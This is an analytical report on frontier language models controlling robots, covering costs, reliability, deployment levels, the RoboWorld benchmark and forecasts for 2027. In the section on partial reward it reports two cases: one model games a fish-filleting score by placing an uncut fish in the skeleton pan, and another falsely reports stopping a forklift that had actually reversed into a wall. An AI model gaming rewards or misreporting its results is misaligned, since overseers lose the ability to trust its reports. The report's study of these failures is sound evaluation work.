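Suppose a person needs five seconds to put an object in a safe, which costs about 3 cents at this wage. Gemini 3.8 Flash's fee of $5 an hour is below the wage, but Flash would take 50 times as long as the person, so the task would cost 12 times as much. Astra with the ultrafast service would take 13 times as long as the person and cost about 140 times as much.

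Part of the gain in speed came from paying for faster service. At high reasoning effort, switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra multiplied the number of sub-tasks per hour by 2.5. The ultrafast service multiplied that rate by another 1.7 and made each sub-task 2.7 times as expensive. A tracking table should therefore show speed and cost from the same configuration side by side.

Cost per sub-task also includes sub-tasks completed in unfinished tasks, whereas the cost of a completed task has to include failed attempts. In the earlier tests by Jia and colleagues, Astra succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts at a six-block tower, and the successful attempts cost $14.93 on average. If the failed attempt cost the same, each finished tower cost $16.59. API fees also exclude the cost of the arms, repairs, and the person who resets the table.

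### Reliability over 1,000 picks a day

In a hypothetical warehouse, a robot picks 1,000 items over a 20-hour day, a person could pick an item in ten seconds, and someone needs three minutes to fix each of the robot's failures.

| Reliability | Failures per day | Average time between failures | Labour spent on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 24 minutes | 150 minutes |
| 99% | 10 | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
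| 99.9% | 1 | 20 hours | 3 minutes |

Picking all 1,000 items by hand would take about 167 minutes. At 95% reliability, the robot saves only 17 minutes of labour a day, which wouldn't pay for the robot. At 99%, it saves more than two hours. Raising reliability to 99.9% saves only another 27 minutes, but it means somebody has to step in only once a day instead of every two hours.

These figures hold only if the robot or a person notices each failure. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows warehouse items, calls for help when it can't handle one. If a robot packs the wrong item and nobody notices, the seller may have to process a return and send a replacement, and may lose the customer.

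High reliability takes a lot of testing to establish. To show with 95% confidence that a robot is at least 95% reliable, a tester needs 59 successes in a row. Showing 99% reliability takes 299, and 99.9% takes about 3,000. Even if a robot succeeded in all 20 of Robocurve's trials for a task, its true success rate could still be 86%.

In the Apple study, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of 108 trials on real hardware, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 91% to 99%. At those rates, a warehouse robot would fail about 10 to 90 of every 1,000 picks. The Apple tasks were harder than single picks, but successful trials took an average of 280 seconds, so 1,000 of them would take more than three days.

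### What deployed robots achieve

Rivière and Denain's February 2026 report for Epoch AI places concrete tasks on five levels of readiness. For each task, it covers the robot that did it best, and most of those robots used purpose-built systems or models trained for robotics.

| Level | What robots have shown | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Cooking simple meals, assembling IKEA furniture |
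| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, cleaning a kitchen |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required abilities, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Folding basic laundry, sorting packages on a conveyor |
| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Delivering food, transporting a person through a building |
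| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Warehouse picking, underwater inspection |

Warehouse picking is the clearest success in robotic manipulation. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put its reliability above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%. Vulcan works at close to human speed, but in an area without people. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot estimated to cost $300,000–500,000, seems to unload boxes from containers faster than a person could, but a worker still has to bring it to the right place.

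Reliability at folding laundry depends heavily on the item. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success with T-shirts and shorts and 75% with harder items such as jeans. DYNA Robotics had a robot fold more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with 99.4% success at about 60% of human speed. Its robots later folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months. Napkins and towels are much more uniform than a family's laundry, so DYNA's results are weak evidence of how well a robot would fold laundry in a home.

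A level also applies only to the task exactly as defined. In one study, a robot inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, at 27 seconds each. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, claims that its humanoids insert connectors on flexible cables with 99% reliability at human speed. Cable insertion is still at "significant limits in lab" because Rivière and Denain defined the task as wiring a computer inside its cramped case, and no robot had tried that.

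Cooking had the widest gap between robot demos and the full task. Robot arms grilled meat for professional chefs, but people had already peeled and cut the ingredients. No robot had cooked a pasta dish, and none had learned new recipes from a few demonstrations by building on existing skills.

Navigation was the most mature area because small errors matter less. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. Rivière and Denain found no official reliability figures for underwater robots, so they inferred a rate well above 99% from several years of commercial use. That is plausible, though customers may tolerate failures when the alternative is sending a diver.

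Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. They argue that long working days can make up for this, but a robot working 20 hours a day matches a person's eight-hour shift only if it is at most 2.5 times slower. Figure's humanoid was about four times slower at sorting packages, so in 20 hours it would do five hours' worth of human work. Speed matters less in a home because the robot can work while its owner is out.

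Transfer to new settings and objects had the least evidence. Most demonstrations used the same setting and kinds of objects as the robot's training. Physical Intelligence was a partial exception, since one of its models folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. That average is compatible with a 95% success rate at folding T-shirts, because companies choose which tasks to train for and demonstrate.

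Evidence from late 2026 changes this picture mainly on how well skills transfer to new conditions and tasks. When RoboDojo's layouts were randomised, GPT-6 Astra kept far more of its success than pretrained policies did. It has also assembled tightly fitting parts with real robot arms, although it is not a robotics model, whereas the insertion skills in Epoch AI's report mostly came from training on the specific task.

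The same results don't qualify laundry for a higher level. Under Epoch AI's definition, a robot can be up to ten times slower than an average person. Astra and its local policy needed 16.3 minutes for one cloth, so they would qualify only if an average person took at least about 1.6 minutes.

### How much work robots could do, and how much would pay

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do about three-quarters of physical job tasks in the US, measured by working time, but are cost-competitive for 0.3% of all job tasks. The study defines robots as autonomous machines that sense and act, so its results cover far more than robots controlled by frontier models.

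To build the index, the researchers went through about 19,000 tasks in some 900 occupations. They rated each physical task by whether current robots can do it and how much the workplace would have to suit the robot. They then weighted the tasks by the time workers spend on them and the number of people in each occupation. Physical tasks made up 46% of US working hours.

The table combines the shares published by El Español with that 46%. It groups the top two levels because their combined share is what remains after subtracting the other two.

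| Rating | Where robots can do the task | Share of physical work | Share of all working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nowhere yet | 26.3% | 12% |
| E1 | In settings built for the robot, such as an assembly line | 49.8% | 23% |
| E2 and E3 | In orderly workplaces such as warehouses (E2), or unpredictable ones such as roads (E3) | 23.9% | 11% |

So the three-quarters figure depends mostly on E1. In settings not built for robots, they can do work that takes up about 11% of US working hours. This also explains why Anthropic's estimate is so high even though Epoch AI found that most manipulation was still in the laboratory.

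Each occupation gets an average score from 0 to 3. Taxi drivers score highest, at 2.2, and nurses and general repair workers score low. Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter* notes that Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to help judge what robots can do. Any error in Claude's knowledge of robots could affect many ratings at once.

A separate index offers some support for the ranking of occupations. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) scores occupations against 16 robot capabilities and also finds transport highly exposed. Removing any one capability hardly changes the index's ranking. But it measures where robots could affect work if the technology were available, so it can't confirm Anthropic's estimate of where robots would save money.

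For that estimate, Anthropic compared the yearly cost of robots with the cost of employing people. Hand packing is one of the few jobs where robots cost less, at $45,400 a year against $49,000 for a person. For welding, cleaning and dishwashing, robots cost 3.8 to almost 6 times as much as people.

Much of the expense of automating a job comes from the tasks around its main one. A robot can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks quality. Automating all of this would cost about five times as much as employing a person, according to *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026). Low wages also make it harder for robots to compete on cost. Workers in highly exposed jobs earn $22.88 an hour on average, against $52.97 in unexposed jobs.

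If robot prices keep falling by 3% a year, as they have in the past, Anthropic expects the share of working hours in which robots are cost-competitive to take 40 years to reach 10%. By then, prices would have fallen by about 70%. 최 reports that a 20% fall in prices would raise the share to only 0.8%.

Some prices are now falling much faster. One Chinese company's humanoids became 72% cheaper on average in two years, according to Minval Politika's *The Economist*, a Russian-language account of an article in that magazine from late November 2026. If the full cost of every robot in Anthropic's estimate fell that fast, the share would reach 10% in about two years instead of 40 years.

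That is very unlikely to happen in every case. An average price can fall because a company starts selling smaller models, and the price of a humanoid doesn't include installation, maintenance or supervision. The 40-year forecast still looks fragile because it depends heavily on a single historical rate.

Using Gemini 3.8 Flash for 40 hours a week would add about $11,300 a year to a robot's running costs, at Robocurve's measured speed and prices. That is about three times a packing robot's $3,600 cost advantage over a person, so the robot would cost more than the person. A frontier model is more likely to pay for itself where it replaces expensive engineering, for example by adapting one robot to the many small tasks around a weld.

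## Estimating the near-term ceiling on autonomous physical tasks

The near-term ceiling is the hardest physical work that models released in the next year are likely to complete at a stated reliability. An estimate has to specify the task (including any time limit), the control interface, the reliability and the date, because changing any of these can change the answer. For example, GPT-6 Astra built the block pyramid in every attempt when it had two hours, but it would probably have failed every attempt with a five-minute limit. A single number, such as an average score, leaves out these conditions.

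An example of a checkable forecast is that by the end of 2027, a publicly available model will write its own code to control a fixed arm and sort ten unfamiliar objects into the right bins, with no mistakes in 95% of trials. To make such a forecast, we need to know where current models fail and whether those failures are likely to last.

### RoboWorld, the hardest current test

Three frontier models completed none of the 25 test tasks in RoboWorld, a set of simulated jobs described in *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026). The researchers chose the 25 simulations using data on US jobs and on how people spend their time, and Claude Opus 5.5 built them. One instance of the model wrote each simulation, and others searched it for errors, such as a pan that leaked sauce through its steel wall.

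The tasks demand much more than moving blocks. In one, the robot must pour between 135 and 165 ml of wine into a glass without spilling, then put the bottle back on its coaster. In another, it must weld a bracket to a plate, and the scoring code checks the solidified metal for gaps and pores. In the hardest whiteboard task, a humanoid must copy a four-colour diagram of the Golden Gate Bridge, leaving at most one square centimetre of stray ink.

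Aggarwal and Welleck tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 at extra-high reasoning effort. The models received only the camera images and joint readings a real robot would have. They could write code and choose among several kinds of command, from gripper positions to motor forces. Each attempt could last three hours, and the simulation paused while the model was thinking.

The researchers also tested the models on 25 easier tasks from the set they had built for training. The table shows how many each model completed with each type of robot.

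| Robot | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arms | 6 of 17 (35%) | 5 of 17 (29%) | 3 of 17 (18%) |
| Two arms on a moving base | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 5 |
| Humanoid | 1 of 3 (33%) | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| All easier tasks | 8 of 25 (32%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |

Aggarwal and Welleck conclude that success drops as a robot's degrees of freedom increase. That is plausible, but these results are weak evidence for it. One more success with the moving base would have put Opus 5.5 at 40%, above its rate with fixed arms. The tasks also differed from one robot to the next. RoboWorld lets testers run the same task with different robots, so they could isolate the effect by comparing a fixed arm with a humanoid.

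The one humanoid success, in which Opus 5.5 had to kick a football into a goal, isn't evidence of balance either. The model built its own simulation of the robot, found that it couldn't keep the robot standing, and designed a kick that struck the ball as the robot fell.

The zero on the test tasks is partly due to the design. Aggarwal and Welleck wanted tasks that current models can't solve, and they used Opus 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 to measure difficulty. They also required the agents to show only that each separate interaction was possible, not that any whole task could be completed. Some of these demonstrations used an added force, such as 2.1 newtons to pull the cap off a marker. Some tasks may therefore be close to impossible with the robots provided. Having a person steer the same simulated robots would provide the missing baseline.

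### What partial reward adds

RoboWorld's scoring code gives each attempt a reward between 0 and 1, which works much like a sub-task score. For a failed weld, for example, the reward is the fraction of the required weld that is sound.

The three models made almost no progress on the test tasks, with average rewards ranging from 0.002 to 0.06. Opus 5.5, the best of them, earned nothing on 16 of the 25 tasks and averaged about 0.17 on the other nine. On the easier tasks, it averaged 0.48. It completed eight of these and averaged about 0.24 on the rest. The next tasks that models complete will probably be among the easier ones that Opus 5.5 failed.

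Astra completed a smaller share of tasks with the moving base than with fixed arms. But its average reward, which gives partial credit, was 0.47 with both, so it got about as far through the tasks on average.

These rewards are only as reliable as the scoring code. In an early version of a barcode-scanning task, an untouched shelf scored higher than a partly scanned one until an auditing agent found the mistake. Models may also try to earn the reward without doing the task. When Opus 5.5 had to fillet a fish, it put the whole uncut fish in the pan meant for the skeleton to get partial credit, but the scoring code detected the meat and gave no credit. A model's own report of success can't replace such a check. Astra reported that it had stopped a forklift with the brake, but the forklift had reversed into a wall.

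### Six questions to ask about a failure

A low score could come from a tight limit, a missing sensor or something the model really can't do. The questions below help tell these apart. The cut-offs are judgement calls, and a tester should set them before seeing the results.

| Question | Sign of a lasting limit | Sign that the limit is lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Does a larger action budget help? | Four times as many actions leave success unchanged | Success rises with the budget, and each release needs fewer actions |
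| Does one added piece of information help? | Even exact object positions barely change the score | A new model with ordinary cameras matches an older one that had the extra information |
| Does practice help on hard versions? | No completed trial after twenty practice runs | Practice raises success on layouts the model hasn't seen |
| Has a stage stayed near zero over several releases? | No success in 60 trials spread over three releases | Repeated successes on a second team's equipment |
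| Are average runs catching up with best runs? | The best run improves and the average doesn't | The average reaches the previous release's best |
| Do gains survive new objects and rooms? | Success falls by more than half in a new room | Success in new rooms rises as fast as in familiar ones |

**Action budget.** *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* expects more actions to help, except perhaps with the bottles. The RoboWorld test tasks look like another exception, since the models earned almost nothing despite a generous limit of three hours with the physics paused. The nine tasks with some reward would still be worth a longer run. When a larger budget helps, the limit is efficiency, which has improved quickly between releases.

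A compass and a cursor helped in the Embody tests, which suggests that better software can already lift one limit on performance. In 11 of their simulations, Aggarwal and Welleck also let Opus 5.5 read the exact state of the scene, including the positions of objects and the forces between them. Its average reward on the first attempt rose from 0.14 to 0.34, so perception was a large part of the problem. Even after three attempts with this information, though, the model earned only 0.41. Choosing and carrying out the movements must account for much of the remaining gap.

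Sometimes the missing information was a better plan. Astra spent more than four hours trying and failing to hold a towel with both grippers. Another model, which had access to the true state of the simulation, suggested folding the towel in stages with one gripper so that the table supported most of the cloth. Astra succeeded about 40 minutes later. In the 11 simulations, similar hints, which contained no coordinates or commands, raised Opus 5.5's first-attempt reward to 0.29.

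Practising the same RoboWorld task with ordinary sensors raised Opus 5.5's reward from 0.14 to 0.22 over three attempts. The scene reset to the same starting state each time, so the model may have been learning one layout rather than the task, as happened when models practised the L-shaped hallway. In a stricter test, Opus 5.5 practised with full information, then did the task with ordinary sensors in changed scenes. Its reward started at 0.17, hardly better than without the practice, but reached 0.29 by the third attempt. This is some evidence that the learning carries over to changed scenes, though it comes from only one model.

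When a model fails all 20 trials of a stage, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, so the table specifies 60 trials. Even a well-established zero doesn't reliably predict another year of failure. Between April and September 2026, OpenAI's models went from under 1% to 22% on RoboDojo in the same harness. But over about a year of releases, no Claude model from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview got a humanoid to stand up. A stage stuck at zero is more likely to jump if its partial scores are rising.

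**Average and best runs.** If the six-month lag between best and average runs on Drone-Bench held elsewhere, a task that a model completes once in ten attempts today would probably be routine within a year. But most hardware studies run too few trials to measure such a lag. RoboWorld gives a rough idea of how much luck and variety among models can add. The best single model completed eight of the easier tasks, while 11 were completed by at least one of the three models.

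**New objects and rooms.** Huang and colleagues scored Opus 5.5 at 96.6 out of 100 for following instructions, 79.3 for robustness and 46.7 for manipulation. These scores suggest that changed conditions reduce its performance less than difficult handling does. But they come from simulation, and changing the lighting or moving a cup is a much milder test than a new building. This question has the least evidence, and the four forecasts below are least certain where they depend on it.

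### The case that general scaling will be enough

Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic state that the gains between their two robot-dog tests did not result from a concerted effort on robotics but "have emerged from much more general scaling". If that is right, large investments in better general-purpose models will also raise the ceiling on autonomous physical tasks, even if robotics laboratories find nothing new.

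Robocurve makes a similar argument using the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's 2019 observation that AI methods that use more computation and data have repeatedly overtaken methods that build in human knowledge. Its researchers say only that general-purpose models "may one day" be comparable to specialised ones, which is more cautious than their title.

*Robot-Use Agents*, by Isola of MIT (2026), gives another reason to expect fast adoption. He says researchers used to dismiss the idea of language models controlling robots directly because the models were slow, had poor spatial understanding and didn't grasp cause and effect. He thinks these limits are beginning to disappear with models such as Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra. Because such a model runs in the cloud, a developer could improve every connected robot by updating the model, without changing the hardware. He concedes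 that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than dedicated systems, and he regards delay and reliability as the main remaining problems.

The best reply is that the evidence from Project Fetch concerns software. Ilie and colleagues acknowledge that none of their tasks involved low-level robot control. Connecting to a sensor and writing a ball detector are programming jobs, and fetching the ball, which depended on fast physical feedback, still failed. Their statement also covers only Anthropic's models, and outsiders can't tell how much robot data OpenAI or Google used in training.

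The later results with real arms are harder to dismiss in this way. Models from three developers improved at the same physical tasks within four months, and Astra fitted together parts with less than a millimetre of clearance. General scaling, or at least something frontier developers have in common, seems to carry over to slow work with a fixed arm, but it is still unclear whether it carries over to fast or forceful work.

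### A weak link that could become a strong one

The Foundation for American Innovation essay argues that robotics labs gain little from new frontier releases because small models, such as the 7-billion-parameter one in Figure's Helix, are already good enough. On this view, a chart of frontier releases is a poor guide to what robots will do next year.

The essay also claims that this could change abruptly. A sufficiently capable model might control robots itself, build simulations accurate enough to train them, work out movements from existing video, or invent a better training method. None of these would necessarily need much new data from real robots. A forecast based on past improvements in robot policies would then be too low.

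The essay appeared a few weeks before Astra, whose performance on RoboDojo looks like the first of those routes. RoboWorld looks like the beginning of the second. In a simulation of a gift box, a frontier model wrote programs that could read the exact state of the scene and succeeded from 96.7% of 2,048 varied starting positions. Aggarwal and Welleck then trained π0.5 on 1,000 successful runs, using only camera images and the robot's own readings. Its success rate on two tasks with the box rose from 0% to 53%, and to 55% with positions, appearances and physics it hadn't seen in training. The trained model matched Opus 5.5's success rate and took about 2 minutes per task, compared with 29 for Opus 5.5.

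That is an impressive way around the speed problem, but it all happened in simulation. If the trained policy worked about as well on a physical box, it would be strong evidence that frontier models can now speed up robot training. If it failed, the link between frontier models and faster robot training would still look weak.

The threshold idea is also hard to refute, since slow progress can always mean that models haven't reached the threshold yet. The essay concedes that robots may need so much real data that no model can work around the need, and it counts the failure of coding agents to transform robotics so far as evidence for that. It also acknowledges that ordinary robot policies might become very good first, in which case the threshold would hardly matter.

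### The case that data and touch will hold robots back

Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, argues that robots lack training data on the scale that made language models work. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest set of robot recordings that Goldberg knew of covered about one year. Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, he writes, but fails for manipulation, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Video doesn't fill the gap because nobody can yet recover precise finger movements from it.

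Goldberg accepts that general methods will win eventually, but questions how soon. In the meantime, he would combine learning with conventional engineering to get robots into paid work, where they would collect data. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting packages. He repeated the data-gap argument in a January 2026 interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026).

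The 100,000-year figure measures an amount of data, so it doesn't predict a date. Ten thousand robots recording around the clock would collect that much in ten years. A robot may also need far less data if the model controlling it has already learned from text and images. This is the strongest answer to the estimate in the 2026 results, because Astra used that knowledge to operate arms for which it had few or no demonstrations.

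Goldberg could reasonably reply that many of the best 2026 results relied on engineering: inverse kinematics, calibrated cameras, software that finds objects, and programs that check each step. Wang and colleagues also describe ready-made functions and planners as the kind of classical engineering that Goldberg says robots need. The results may therefore support his method but weaken his timetable.

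Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has built humanoids since the 1990s, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that learning from raw data succeeded with speech, images and text only because people had already worked out how to record and prepare the right signals. Nobody has done that for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, with around 1,000 in each fingertip. Companies that train humanoids on video of hands are leaving out all of this touch data.

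Brooks's best example of how much dexterity depends on touch is an experiment from a Swedish laboratory. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long. Brooks expects more than ten years to pass before anyone profitably deploys humanoids with even minimal dexterity.

The woman did light the match, though. She could still feel forces elsewhere in her hand and had a lifetime of practice, so the experiment doesn't show that a robot could do the same. But it suggests that eyesight and retries can partly replace touch, given enough time. Astra and Opus 5.5 also used them to handle grasps that their grippers couldn't feel.

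Brooks also cited the Robot Olympics as a list of things that humanoids couldn't do, and added that anyone could easily think of another thirty tasks. Robots have since completed the list, but because people can always add more tasks, his argument needs a different test. It would count against his argument if a robot without touch sensors handled a wide range of unfamiliar, delicate objects as reliably as a robot with them.

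Goldberg and Brooks both have companies in warehouse automation, where wheeled robots, robot arms and conventional engineering compete with humanoids for investment. Frontier developers have the opposite interest. These interests don't settle the argument, but they are a reason to prefer testable predictions.

The three views predict different lasting failures. If general scaling is enough, the next releases should improve at grasping, placing and using tools together. If touch is the limit, grasping should keep improving while tasks that depend on force lag behind. Early evidence slightly favours the second pattern. Astra recovered from failed grasps about twice as often as from failures in which a tool made contact without effect, and Huang and colleagues still list fine physical interaction and control of many-fingered hands as difficult. However, the tight assembly tasks needed no touch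 sensor. Du and colleagues mention a study, GPT-GEAR, that tests the question directly by examining how Astra uses touch readings.

### Four estimates for the end of 2027

The probabilities below are subjective estimates. Each is the chance that at least one frontier model released by the end of 2027 meets the standard on real hardware, in tests run by someone other than its developer.

| Task | Interface | Standard | Estimate |
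|---|---|---|---|
| Sort ten unfamiliar objects into bins | Fixed arm, gripper positions and code | No mistakes in 95% of trials, 30 minutes each | 75% |
| Find a named room in an unfamiliar building and return | Speed and turn commands, with mapping software | 80% of trials across five buildings | 70% |
| Put away 20 objects in an unfamiliar living room | Arms on a moving base, any interface | All 20 in 80% of trials, two hours each | 10% |
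| Keep a standing humanoid balanced for one minute | Motor forces, in real time | Half of trials | Under 2% |

**Sorting with a fixed arm.** Opus 5.5 already completed 96% of trials in the Apple study, some of which were harder than sorting. Most sorting mistakes are reversible, so a model that checks the bins can move a misplaced object. Models do better with more actions and extra information, and newer models grasp better, which suggests that the limit on this task is lifting.

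The standard is still demanding, because a model that couldn't correct its mistakes would need to place each object correctly 99.5% of the time to get all ten right in 95% of trials. Transparent, floppy or very thin objects could easily prevent that. In RoboWorld, pouring and welding weren't easy even with a fixed arm. The estimate should fall below 50% if, by mid-2027, the best model completes fewer than 85% of trials with objects that an independent laboratory chose after the model's release. The estimate doesn't cover warehouse speed or 99.9% reliability, which are much less likely.

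**Navigating an unfamiliar building.** A wrong turn usually just delays the robot, though a fall down the stairs could end the attempt. The main weakness in the July tests was in tracking the robot's position, which ordinary mapping software does well. A model that can call such software mainly has to read signs, choose where to look and recognize when it has arrived. Astra's reported results on Drone-Bench suggest it can handle several of these steps in one office.

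With only a camera, the estimate would be about 40%. Every model failed the office loop, and practice didn't help on long courses that models had to plan in advance. That figure would rise a lot if a model completed several unaided loops of a building it had never seen. If Astra's successors passed Drone-Bench in the original office but failed most of its stages in a second one, 70% would be too high even with mapping software.

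**Tidying a room.** The main obstacle is probably the number of chances to fail, rather than speed. To put away all 20 objects in 80% of trials, a model would need to be 98.9% reliable on each object after any retries. Even if it handled each object as reliably as Opus 5.5 completed trials at the Apple team's tables, it would put away all 20 only 47% of the time. At the 35.5 sub-tasks an hour that Opus 5.5 managed with fixed arms, the job would take about 34 minutes, plus driving time.

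A living room would be harder to tidy than a table because the robot has to find objects under furniture, decide where they belong, position its base before each grasp and avoid knocking things over. Opus 5.5 and Astra each completed only one of RoboWorld's five easier tasks with a moving base, and robots of any kind had shown little transfer to new homes. The chance of putting away half of the objects is much higher, perhaps 60%. The 10% estimate would be too low if a model cleared whole rooms without help in 5 of 10 unfamiliar homes by mid-2027, or completed most of those five RoboWorld tasks in new layouts.

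**Balancing a humanoid by direct control.** The control-speed gap is about eight doublings, so closing it in a year would take a doubling every six weeks. Faster service from developers has so far given less than one doubling. Balance also depends on timing. Wu and colleagues found that Astra planned movements of similar size regardless of how long they were meant to last, which suggests that it handles timing poorly.

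A test of whether a model can balance a humanoid has to exclude commands that hold the motors in a fixed position, because a humanoid with stiff joints may stand for a while without the model's help. The chance of balancing for a minute is higher in a paused simulator than in real time, perhaps 25%, since Berman and colleagues measured gains in keeping the humanoid upright from Opus 4 to Opus 4.7. The real-time estimate would need to change if a developer offered a frontier model that could send 50 or more commands a second, especially if that model had already balanced the robot in a paused simulator.

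Failure at this task would do little to limit what frontier models can do with humanoids. When Astra's robot fell over in the whiteboard task, the model ran a pretrained policy for getting up.
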